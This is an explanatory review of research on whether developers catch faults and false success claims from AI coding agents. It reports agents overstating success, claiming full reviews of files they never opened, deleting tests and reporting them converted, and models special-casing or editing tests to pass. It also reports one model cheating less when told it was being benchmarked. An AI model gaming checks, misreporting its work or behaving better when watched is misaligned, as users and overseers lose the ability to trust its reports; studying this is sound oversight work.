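Researchers can measure how well people catch faults by giving them code or answers with known faults and counting how many they accept. Surveys can only show how often programmers say they check AI-written code. The best-known experiments used models from 2022 to 2024, which made far more mistakes than current ones. The error rates they found are therefore mostly of historical interest, but the reasons people missed the mistakes have probably changed less.

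### Wrong answers that read well

Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, put 517 Stack Overflow questions to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and found errors in 52% of the answers. They then showed eight of the questions to 12 people with programming experience, 11 of them students. Each question came with ChatGPT's answer and one by a human programmer, in the same format. ChatGPT's answer was wrong for five of the eight. The participants had 20 minutes and got through about five questions each. They could run code and search the web, but could not look up the question on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT about it. The participants failed to recognise 39% of the wrong answers.

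All 12 participants tested code from at least one answer. But running code exposes only faults in the code, and most of the mistakes were elsewhere. Of the wrong answers in the full set, 54% reflected a misunderstanding of a concept in the question, while 28% contained faulty code. For example, one person asked why the file-upload area of a web page did not work. ChatGPT treated this as a question about uploading files and suggested, among other things, setting the file's path. The human answer was to give the upload area the right identifier.

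Seven participants said that ChatGPT's logical, easy-to-read explanations had led them to believe wrong answers, and six blamed their own lack of expertise. Kabir and colleagues also observed that participants often missed errors when checking meant setting up the code in an editor or reading long documentation. Still, the group did not do badly overall. On average, they rated the human answers 4.4 out of 5 for correctness and ChatGPT's 3.2, and they preferred the human answer about two-thirds of the time.

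The experiment is weak evidence about faked success, because ChatGPT was answering questions, not reporting on its own work. But it is a reason for caution with a coding agent's summary, which is also fluent prose that a programmer can believe without running anything.

### Wrong programs that pass simple tests

Developers often train models by rewarding output that human judges approve of. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) suspected that this could teach a model to convince the judges without improving its work. They had too few human judgements of code to train on, so they used simple tests as a stand-in. People who checked programs in a pilot wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each one, so the researchers rewarded a small model, DeepSeek-Coder-7B, whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for a problem. Each problem came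 with 34 tests on average.

Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, then judged programs that the model had written before and after this training. The programs were attempts to solve hard algorithmic puzzles. The students had ten minutes for each program and could run it and write their own tests. They did not know which version of the model had written it, and they earned up to $9 for a confident correct verdict.

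The students accepted 29.6% of the wrong programs before the model was trained and 47.9% afterwards, so their detection rate fell from about 70% to about 52%. Even these rates overstate how many wrong programs they recognized, because the researchers counted a verdict of "50% sure" as a rejection. The students also approved more of the trained model's programs overall, but hardly more of them were correct.

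The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. The earlier model's wrong programs usually failed a student's first test, but the trained model's could pass all three to five. They were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, which left the students more dependent on their tests. For one puzzle, the students accepted the trained model's program, which passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, but not the earlier model's, which passed 58.3%.

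Wen and colleagues also tried rewarding the model only when its program passed all of a problem's tests. This version wrote more correct programs, and its incorrect ones misled people far less often.

Of the five main experiments in this section, this one bears most directly on whether programmers notice faked success, because the trained model's programs looked finished but were not. The students had a harder job than most programmers do, though. The travel company's programmer knows how 14 July 2025 should look in the database, but a student with an unfamiliar puzzle first has to work out the right answer to each test. That is practical only for simple inputs, which the training had rewarded the model for getting right. The students also had no colleagues to ask and no existing tests to run. The sample was small. Nine of the ten students made more errors on the trained model's programs,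 and the result only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

People did worse in a parallel experiment where they had nothing to run. The 35 participants, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, read a long passage and had three minutes to choose between two answers to a question about it, with a model arguing for one of them. Before the model's training, they accepted its wrong answers 41.0% of the time in one version of the experiment and 46.7% in the other. After training, they accepted 65.1% and 70.2%. Random guessing would have led them to accept about 50%. The two experiments' tasks and time limits differed too much to show that running code made the difference, but the result is consistent with prose being harder to check than a program.

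### Insecure code that works

Even a patient programmer's tests miss some faults. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, 2022) gave 47 people short programming tasks with security pitfalls. Two-thirds of the participants were undergraduates and 15% were professionals. The researchers randomly assigned 33 of them an assistant that ran on OpenAI's Codex, which was then a code-completion model, not the current agent of the same name. The other 14 had no assistant, but everyone could use the web. The researchers graded the solutions to five tasks by hand.

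| Task | Secure solutions with the assistant | Secure solutions without it | A fault that an ordinary run does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a message | 21% | 43% | Someone can alter the message unnoticed |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% | The signature depends on a weak source of random numbers |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% | A link inside the folder leads to files outside it |
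| Add a name and age to a database | 36% | 50% | A specially written name runs as a database command |
| Write a number with commas, in the language C | 21% | 14% | Extreme numbers overflow the space for them |

On every task, people with the assistant also rated their answers as more secure, on average, than the other group rated theirs. One participant asked the assistant for code to sign a message, added a missing line, wrote tests that passed and submitted an insecure solution. Another told the researchers, "I will test this later but I'll trust my AI for now". Participants who trusted the assistant less did better. On the folder task, those with secure solutions rated their trust in it at 1.5 out of 5, and those with insecure ones at 4.0. People with security experience copied the assistant's code less often on most tasks.

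With only 14 people in the comparison group, 21% means three people. Across all five tasks, after the researchers adjusted for experience, the assistant's effect narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). Sandoval and colleagues found a smaller effect. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) describes their experiment, in which people writing C with an assistant produced only 10% more security bugs than people without one. This agrees with the last row of the table, where Perry and colleagues also found no clear harm. Models have improved as well. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* reports a 2023 replication in which the share of insecure code suggestions had dropped from about 37% to 27%.

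The participants asked for code that signed a message, and the code signed it, so none of this was faked success. But if a company had asked both groups for feedback on how secure their code was, the group that mostly wrote the less secure code would have given the more favorable reports.

### What reviewers catch after the tests pass

Experienced reviewers have caught problems that automated tests missed. In August 2025, METR had an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent could not see the tests, and it passed them 38% of the time. METR left out several runs in which the agent had found the human solution online. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the agent's patches (proposed changes), including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge into the project. Of the four that had passed, one did not do its main job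 correctly, all lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes to fix a patch that had passed, compared with the average of 1.3 hours that people had taken to do the original tasks.

Four passing patches is a small sample, and METR's staff did not run the projects. METR (2026) published a larger comparison in March of that year. Four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 patches by five models from mid-2024 to late 2025, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each patch. Most of the patches had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of real software faults. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of those that passed, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions.

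That inconsistency was considerable, because the maintainers also rejected 32% of a sample of human patches that their projects had accepted. Many of their objections to the models' patches were about style, and others were that a patch broke something else or failed to fix the reported problem. Maintainers found more patches that failed to fix the problem from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from its predecessor, although the newer model passed more tests. Claude 4 Opus passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly more of its patches, because many of the additional passing patches were poorly written. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mainly in code quality.

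A patch that passes its tests without solving the problem looks like a success, so this comparison is also evidence about whether maintainers notice faked success. The result is encouraging, because the maintainers spotted such patches without being able to run the project's tests. However, METR had no independent record of which patches were faulty. It could count the maintainers' objections but not the faults they missed, so the comparison gives no detection rate.

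OpenAI points out that tests may also reject valid solutions, because programmers in open-source projects write them to check one particular change. This seems to have mattered little here. METR showed the maintainers a small set of patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and they found a valid patch for only one of the problems.

Reviewers at ordinary companies also seem to be objecting more. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million work events from 718 firms. After the firms adopted coding agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a literature review, cites figures from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. Their individual output rose, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change rose several times faster. Reviewers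 are probably catching more faults and also letting more through.

### Judging one output and judging the tool

Programmers can judge each piece of code well and still be wrong about whether the assistant helps them. The travel company's programmer can test a date function in a minute. To find out whether the assistant saved her time this month, she would need to know how long the same work would have taken without it, which she never gets to see.

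*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, METR, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks from those projects and completed 246 of them. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, which mostly meant the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and at the end they estimated that it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

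The same developers were demanding about individual outputs. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. The quality of the finished work was similar with and without AI. They also had a fair sense of which tasks would take longer, with a correlation of about 0.6 between their forecasts and the actual times. But they misjudged how much the AI contributed. Easier work may feel faster, and some of them said that working with AI took less effort, though METR rated the evidence for this explanation as unclear. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting, reviewing and doing nothing visible.

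The trial offers no evidence on whether programmers notice faked success. A developer can reject every bad patch and still lose time, partly because rejecting them takes time.

The slowdown finding is out of date. METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks, and reported on it in February 2026. METR (2026) estimated that tasks took the original developers 18% less time with AI and the new recruits 4% less, but the margins of error were wide enough to include no effect. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) called the results an unreliable signal.

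The real gain was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks in case the coin toss ruled out AI. One wrote that they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

People's own estimates have risen much further. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents gave lower estimates of how much more valuable their work had become, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the wording of the question. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 result, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could examine public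 work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase. At the time, the only study METR knew of that had compared people's estimates with measurements of the same people was its own 2025 trial, so it is unclear whether programmers still overrate AI's help.

Large gains from AI are at least plausible now. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published in November, participants had eight hours to make a program run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot did not measure the gain over working without AI, but that gain is presumably larger.

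Programmers who reject an assistant's code or push back on it are usually judging one output, and they have a fair chance of being right. A renewed subscription mostly reflects their opinion of the tool as a whole. In METR's first trial, the developers tended to keep using Cursor although it had slowed them down, so a company that counted renewals would have concluded that they were satisfied. They may have had a good reason to keep using it, if they valued easier work more than speed.

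## What developers catch in recorded sessions

In most of those experiments, people checked unfamiliar code under time pressure. Recorded sessions show programmers working at their own pace on their own projects, where missed faults have consequences for them. But the recordings only show the faults that users mentioned to the agent, so a user's messages look the same whether she missed a fault or there was none.

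### How often users object

Most of the recent studies use the same collection of sessions, which Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) gathered for *SWE-chat*. The sessions come from public projects whose developers had installed Entire, a tool that saves each session with a coding agent and links it to the code the developer finally committed. By September 2026 the collection held almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 projects. About 69% of the sessions were with Claude Code.

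Users objected in about half of all turns in the Claude Code sessions, interrupting the agent in 4.5% and pushing back after it had finished in 45.7%. The agent stopped to ask a question in only about 3%. A language model sorted the pushback into corrections, rejections and reports of failure. In one failure report, the agent had said it fixed a feature, and the user replied with a screenshot showing it still broken.

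A correction can also be a user adding a detail she had left out or changing her mind about the approach, so the corrections do not mean that half of the agent's work was faulty. Pushback was most common, at 74%, in two kinds of work, one of which was building the visible parts of websites and apps, where a programmer can see a misplaced button at once.

Baumann and colleagues also found that 59.4% of the lines that agents wrote ended up in a commit, and that developers deleted most of the rest. The figure was 44.3% in the first release of the collection, in April 2026. Agents have probably improved since then, but the collection has also more than tripled in size and now covers many more projects.

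In 41% of sessions, which the researchers class as vibe coding, the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code. Users kept 65.0% of the agent's lines in these sessions, compared with 55.9% in sessions where both the person and the agent wrote code. The researchers note that the agent's work may have been better or users may have looked at it less closely.

The security results favour the second explanation. An automatic scanner found 0.47 new weaknesses per 1,000 lines in vibe-coded commits, 0.15 in shared work and 0.12 where people wrote all the code. Yet users pushed back at about the same rate in all three kinds of session, so their objections were mostly not about the extra security flaws.

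The collection also omits some faults that users noticed, because the tool does not publish a session if the developer gives up and throws away the agent's work. A language model gave the recorded sessions an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that the average would be 58.6 if a fifth of all sessions had been abandoned and scored zero. The developers also chose to publish their sessions, and about 16% of the sessions come from the project that makes Entire.

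### What the objections were about

Tang and colleagues combined the first release of this collection with sessions saved by another tool, SpecStory. They had GPT-5.4 pick out episodes from each session in which the developer's objection revealed that something had gone wrong between developer and agent. A second pass discarded almost half of the candidates because the conversation did not support them, which left 16,118 episodes. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

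The most common complaint, in 38.33% of episodes, was that the agent had broken an explicit instruction. The agent had misread what the developer wanted in 26.95% and written faulty code in 17.82%. An episode could fall into more than one category. Inaccurate self-reporting, the category closest to faked success, appeared in 22.58%. Typically the agent said that an upload, test or deployment had worked, and the developer's next message showed that it had not.

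Developers objected to false reports more often than to bad code, at least in writing. Tang and colleagues note that a programmer can fix a small bug in the editor without mentioning it, and the recordings would not show the fix.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, episodes per user message fell, but false reports made up a growing share of them. Part of this growth may come from a shift toward command-line sessions, where false reports made up 26.66% of episodes, compared with 20.36% in code editors. The share also rose within each type of session, but not by enough to rule out chance.

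The damage was mostly small. In 90.50% of episodes, the only harm was to the developer's effort and trust. Another 8.44% did damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 of the 16,118 episodes did damage that was hard to reverse, such as rewriting a project's history and deleting unsaved work. These figures probably understate the damage, because the sample includes only faults that developers noticed while still talking to the agent, when repair is easiest. Faults that nobody noticed had longer to do harm. The model's severity labels also matched the experts' only 64% of the time.

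Tang and colleagues could see a resolution in just 9.33% of episodes, partly because developers often move on without mentioning that a problem is solved. In 91.49% of these visible resolutions the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, in 5.52% the developer took over, and in 2.99% the agent corrected itself. The researchers found episodes by looking for objections, so the count leaves out mistakes that an agent repaired before the developer wrote anything, and the last figure is not evidence that agents almost never catch their own errors.

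### False claims in the agents' reports

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied those of Tang's episodes in which the user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported. They sorted 339 such claims into four categories, counting a few in more than one.

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
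|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after 225 tests passed, but it had sent the changes to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending to-do items when the folder held ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent named one component as the cause of missing sound without having isolated it |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported a new version as healthy, but the health check was of an older version |

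In many of these cases the agent had done real work. The 225 tests did pass, and the changes did go somewhere.

In one case, a developer reported errors about missing tables in a database. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create the tables, and told the user that they would now exist before the programs that needed them started. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. Only after the user objected did the agent look inside the routine, where it found that the routine threw away every command it was given. A simplified routine with the same fault looks like this:

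```python
for chunk in commands.split(";"):
    if chunk.strip().startswith("--"):
        continue
    database.run(chunk)
```

The routine cuts a file of database commands into chunks and runs them one by one. Each chunk consisted of a comment, which is a note for human readers marked by two dashes, followed by a command. The second and third lines look like a sensible way to skip comments, but they skipped the whole chunk, so the routine ran no commands and created no tables.

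Someone who read only the agent's edit would have found the calls and their placement reasonable. The user found the fault by restarting the server, which takes seconds and no special skill. If the missing tables had belonged to a feature that customers used once a year, a restart might not have revealed the fault.

After a challenge, users in these cases wrote an average of 4.3 more messages before the matter was settled, and the agent worked for an average of 12.7 minutes. A few very long cases raised these averages, and the medians were three messages and 5.6 minutes. The times exclude the time users spent reading and thinking between messages. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90% in a random sample from other sessions.

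All these cases began with a challenge, so they can't show how often agents make false claims. To estimate that, Yang and colleagues drew 500 sessions at random and took one report of work from each where they could, which gave them 435 reports. They compared the claims in each report with the agent's records up to that point. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and three or more in 57 of those.

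This doesn't mean that more than a third of the tasks failed. A claim counted as unfaithful if it went beyond what the records established, even if it later turned out to be true. Both a harmless miscount and a false claim that the software was running could count. Yang and colleagues set aside claims that the records could not settle, and they say the figure applies to their sample, not to the whole collection.

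They then built an automatic detector on GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The same model found only 60% when they just asked it whether the report contained any. The researchers scored the detector against their own annotations, so the detector and the annotations may share the same mistakes. Even so, the result suggests a company with access to the logs could find most false claims without waiting for a user to complain.

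### Why a user who reads only the report would not notice

An agent's final report leaves out most of what the agent did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' final messages with their logs in 5,115 sessions. A typical session contained 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. The omitted part is often what the reader needs. In one session, the agent reported "All tests pass" when it had only searched through the test files and had not run any tests, which a reader could not have known from that sentence alone.

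Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested whether agents overstate what they have reviewed, using a benchmark called OverclaimBench. They gave agents running on 12 models a folder of files to review, for example to audit the security of a billing service or to decide whether a payments service was ready for release. Each folder was small enough for the model to handle all its text at once. The researchers asked each agent to explain what its review had covered, and put no pressure on it to hide anything. They counted a file as opened if the agent had seen at least one line that appeared only in that file.

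Even by this generous standard, agents skipped at least one file in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. The agent claimed to have reviewed everything in 52.8% of these incomplete runs, did not mention the gap in 27.5%, and admitted it in the remaining fifth. Claude Fable 5 opened every file in 47 of its 100 runs, the highest rate of any model. The models date from mid-2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

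The researchers had planted defects in the folders. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed these defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened every file.

A user can check a repair by running the program, as the user with the missing tables did, but she has no such test for a review. A report that lists two problems and describes a complete review looks finished even if the agent never opened a file containing a third. She could compare the log with the list of files, but few of the developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed kept or audited such records. She could also read all the files herself, but she used the agent to avoid doing that. In this respect she is not much better off than the man with the headache, although she does have a log to check.

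### Why the percentages cannot be compared

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports a much lower figure than any of these. Zhang works at Transluce, which studies the behaviour of AI systems, and used a language model to look for sessions in which the agent oversold its success. Severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions. In one example, the agent could not convert a test to a new format, deleted it, and reported "Integration Tests Converted". The figure was 0.1% in 3,627 of Transluce's own sessions. The tasks, models and users all differed between the two groups, so the reason for the gap is unclear.

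The low figure does not contradict the high ones, because the studies counted different things.

| Study | Figure | Share of what | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 22.58% | Episodes in which a developer objected | The objection concerned a false report |
| Yang and colleagues | 37.24% | Sampled work reports | At least one false or unsupported claim |
| Zhang | 1.8% | Sessions | Overselling that was flagrant or had serious consequences |
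| Smyth and colleagues | 80.4% | Benchmark runs in which the agent skipped a file | The report claimed a full review or did not mention the gap |

Suppose the travel company's programmer has one long session in which the agent sends her five reports, two of which contain a false claim. She objects to one of the false claims and, separately, to three things unrelated to the reports. Then 40% of the reports are unfaithful, but inaccurate self-reporting makes up 25% of the episodes in which she objects. The share of sessions with a false claim is 100%, or zero if only serious claims count and neither was serious. If she were more careful and challenged both false reports, the share of episodes would rise to 40%, although the agent had behaved no worse.

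Measured rates also depend on how strict the judge is. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific requests to agents, had three judges assess each run. At least one judge found overclaiming in 54.4% of runs, at least two in 26.9%, and all three in 12.9%. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a model to decide whether the logs supported agents' claims. In a sample of 99 claims, the model accepted 67%, while a person who read the same logs accepted 36%, so the researchers drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts.

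### The share of false reports that users challenge

None of these studies measured what share of unfaithful reports users challenged, which is the detection rate that matters most here. Tang and colleagues counted only what users objected to. Yang and colleagues sampled reports whether or not anyone had objected, but their annotators used only records made before each report, so they did not count later objections. Smyth and colleagues' study involved no users.

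Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich came closest to testing whether developers catch false reports from coding agents. They compared sessions in which the developer later changed or removed the agent's code with sessions in which the developer left it alone. The agent's reports omitted 1.6 percentage points more of its actions in the sessions where the code was changed or removed. But a report can omit things without being false, and developers edit code for many reasons.

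The published figures allow a very rough guess at how often users challenge false reports. Tang found about 3,600 false-report episodes in 20,574 sessions, so users challenged a report in at most 18% of sessions. Yang checked one report per session and found an unfaithful claim in 37% of them, so at least that share of sessions contained an unfaithful report. If the two sets of sessions were alike, users would have challenged a report in no more than about half of the sessions that contained an unfaithful one. But the sets were not alike, many of the claims Yang counted were too minor to be worth a complaint, and Tang's method missed some objections, so this is only a hint that many false reports go unchallenged.

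A proper measurement would need two steps:

1. Annotators compare a random sample of reports with the agents' logs and mark each unfaithful claim and how much it matters, without seeing what the user did next.
2. Other annotators read the rest of the session, and later sessions and commits in the same project. For each marked claim, they record whether the user objected, quietly repaired the work, discarded it, or built on it.

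The detection rate would be the share of unfaithful claims that users objected to, repaired or discarded because of the fault. Yang and colleagues have done the first step for 435 reports, and other researchers can access the sessions those reports came from.

Researchers still couldn't tell whether a user who didn't respond to the last report in a session was satisfied, fooled or busy. Abandoned sessions would also be missing. And a user who noticed a false claim but decided that it didn't matter would look the same as one who believed it. To tell those two apart, researchers would have to ask users soon after the session, or arrange for volunteers to receive some reports with known false claims during their ordinary work.

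### If developers look less closely

Tang and colleagues warn against treating the low rate of damage as evidence that the agents are safe. They attribute it to developers catching mistakes as they happen, though the mistakes still take up their time and irritate them. Catching mistakes this way is harder when a programmer hands over a long task and comes back to a report than when she watches each change in an editor. They conclude that "the implicit safety guarantee of continuous developer review is unlikely to scale".

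Their own data offer some support for this. Developers tend to delegate larger tasks in command-line sessions, and 7.82% of the damaging episodes in those sessions affected something outside the project, such as an online service, compared with 1.60% in editor sessions. The two groups also used different agents for different work, so delegation may not be the whole explanation.

Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, shows what can happen when nobody objects to a coding agent's mistakes. Gupta gave ten agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the one before. The agents completed 95% of requests given separately, but only 51% of those in chains. An agent would declare a request done because its own tests passed, even though the code was broken, and the next request then failed about twice as often. The agents rarely found the mistake later. When asked whether a piece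 of code was correct, they were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

Telling the agent once that something was wrong and letting it attempt one repair raised completion in chains of requests from 51% to 59%. Mistakes the agent had repaired no longer harmed later requests. The message didn't need to explain the fault, so an untrained user who could see that something had failed could have sent it. In the experiment, though, the messages came from a check that could identify the failed requests. A programmer who reads only the agent's reports would often not know when to send one.

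## How a reported fault leads to a corrected model

When a user tells an agent that something is wrong, the agent may repair that piece of work, but the next user will meet the same fault unless the company behind the agent learns of it and changes the model or the software around it. Anthropic has described two such corrections. In the first, its own monitoring found a fault in Claude 3.7 Sonnet before release. In the second, a year later, users noticed that Claude Code had got worse while Anthropic's test results still looked normal.

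### Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, published with the model in February 2025, describes special-casing, which means writing code that passes particular tests without solving the general problem. On a coding task, the model usually tried several general solutions first, ran the tests and debugged. After repeated failures, it sometimes special-cased the tests or changed them to match its output. This was most likely when the tests contradicted each other or an unusual case would not fit a general solution.

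Anthropic traced the behaviour to reward hacking during reinforcement learning. User testing before release missed it because it was rare in normal use and mostly appeared after the model had failed several times, which rarely happens when testers give it tasks it can do.

Automated classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories, found the pattern in the transcripts of the model's training. It was not hard to recognise, because the model often labelled it with a code comment such as "special case for test XYZ". The testers probably had the skill to spot such comments but not the opportunity.

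The classifiers also had to be run on the right transcripts. Anthropic also ran some over the model's reasoning in 9,833 conversations, drawn at random from a varied set of prompts. It was checking for reward hacking, among other things, and found none, although it had first discovered some reward hacking with this kind of monitoring.

Anthropic changed the training before launch and said this partial fix made special-casing much rarer in typical use. It suggested that customers who still had trouble tell the model to write general solutions, and watch for unexpected changes to test files or long cycles of editing one file and rerunning the tests.

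Little of what developers reported to Anthropic after the release is public. In May 2025, Anthropic acknowledged in the system card for its Claude 4 models that 3.7 Sonnet had tended to hard-code and special-case. On at least one forum, news of the fault then passed from the company to its users. Taucher (2025) copied the passage into a forum for users of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and remarked that he had long urged developers to read system cards.

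### Special-casing in later models

In August 2025, in its system card for Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic published reward-hacking rates for four models.

| Test | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding problems that tempt models to cheat, judged by a classifier | 44% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| The same problems, judged by hidden tests | 23% | 12% | 13% | 14% |
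| Impossible tasks, minimal instructions | 78% | 51% | 51% | 52% |
| Impossible tasks, with an instruction not to cheat | 80% | 7% | 19% | 18% |

The impossible tasks resemble real requests, but a bug, a missing component or a contradictory demand rules out an honest solution. The model works until it says it can't solve the task or cheats. Telling 3.7 Sonnet to write only general solutions made no difference on these tasks, although its system card had recommended such an instruction. The instruction may have worked better on solvable tasks.

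The rate measured by the classifier fell by roughly 70% to 90% after 3.7 Sonnet, but the rate measured by hidden tests fell by less than half. Programs can fail hidden tests because of ordinary mistakes, as some did in *EVILGENIE*, so this gap doesn't prove that the classifier missed subtler hacks. The measurements also contained errors. Anthropic had earlier reported that, when told not to cheat, Opus 4 cheated on 5% of the impossible tasks and Sonnet 4 on 10%. It later corrected these figures to 19% and 7%, which reversed the order of the two models.

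Progress on impossible tasks has been slower since. According to *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings, Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45% of impossible coding problems and Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, on 37.5%. When told not to cheat, they still did so on 37.5% and 20%. Claude Opus 4.7, released the same month as Mythos Preview, cheated on 45% without the instruction and 12.5% with it. If the tasks are comparable with those of 2025, the 2026 models cheated somewhat less than the Claude 4 models when neither group had the instruction, but not clearly less when both did.

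In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the outside tester peralice (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2, the newest model, cheated in about 10% of runs on an unfinished benchmark, against about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best. Fable's accounts of its solutions sounded honest, and peralice, a specialist who was looking for cheating, nearly accepted them and at first suspected that the grading program had flagged innocent runs. Looking more closely, peralice then found that the numbers in Fable's code differed from the ones it had reported by enough to change what the solution did.

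In one task with an obvious way to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line to the prompt saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate dropped to 7%. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if it holds up, low cheating rates in recognisable tests may understate how often the newest models cheat in ordinary use.

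### What went wrong with Claude Code in 2026

When Claude Opus 4.6 was released in February 2026, its default reasoning effort in Claude Code, which controls how long the model thinks, was high. Some users complained that it thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default to medium, which in its tests was slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic's 23 April postmortem, attributes the later complaints about quality to this change and two others.

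| Change | In effect | What users noticed | Why Anthropic let it through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | 4 March to 7 April | Less intelligent work | Its tests found a small loss, which it judged worth the speed |
| Deletion of old reasoning, with a bug | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices | The bug affected only sessions left idle for over an hour, and unrelated experiments hid it |
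| Instruction to write shorter messages | 16 to 20 April | Worse code | Weeks of testing found no loss |

An example shows how the bug in the middle row affected users. Suppose the travel company's programmer was changing the booking form with Claude Code, and Claude reasoned that it must leave the date format alone because the reminder emails depended on it. She then took more than an hour for lunch. Anthropic meant the software to delete Claude's older reasoning once, when she returned, because resending it would use more of her allowance. Instead, the software deleted all but the latest piece of reasoning each time she sent a message for the rest of the session. Claude could see its earlier edits but not its reasons for them, so it might well have changed the date format. Anthropic also thinks the repeated deletions made its systems reprocess text that they would normally have stored,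 which used up some customers' allowances faster.

The faulty code had passed several human and automated reviews, many tests and a period of use by Anthropic's staff. Anthropic later had its models review the same change, along with the related code. Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not.

### Why the reports looked like ordinary variation

Anthropic began investigating in early March, but found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. Suppose a million sessions a day normally bring 10,000 complaints that the model has got worse, give or take 1,000. A bug that spoils 20,000 of those sessions and prompts one in twenty of the affected users to complain would add 1,000 complaints, which is within the normal range.

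The same request can also produce good work one day and poor work the next, so after a bad week a user can't easily tell whether the model changed or the poor results were chance. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* mentions another possible explanation, that people had grown used to a tool that once amazed them and were now noticing its flaws. The changes also affected different groups of users at different times, so the complaints did not describe a single fault.

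Anthropic's staff use Claude Code constantly, but they were little help at first in finding the deletion bug, because an experiment that ran only inside the company and a change to how the program displayed reasoning both happened to suppress it. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use exactly the version that customers get.

Users' own records were harder to dismiss than their impressions. In early April Stella Laurenzo, who directs an AI group at the chip company AMD, published an analysis on GitHub of her team's work with Claude Code. The analysis covered 6,852 sessions and 234,760 actions by the agent, according to Claw Times, which relayed a report in The Register. The team's script flagged cases where Claude tried to stop early, avoid responsibility for a problem or ask for needless permission. It flagged no cases before 8 March and an average of ten a day from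 then to the end of the month. The number of times Claude read code before an edit also fell from 6.6 to two.

The rise began more than two weeks before the deletion bug existed, so the bug can't have caused it. It began four days after Anthropic lowered the default effort, but that doesn't prove the lower effort caused it. The team's work could also have changed, although Laurenzo described it as very consistent.

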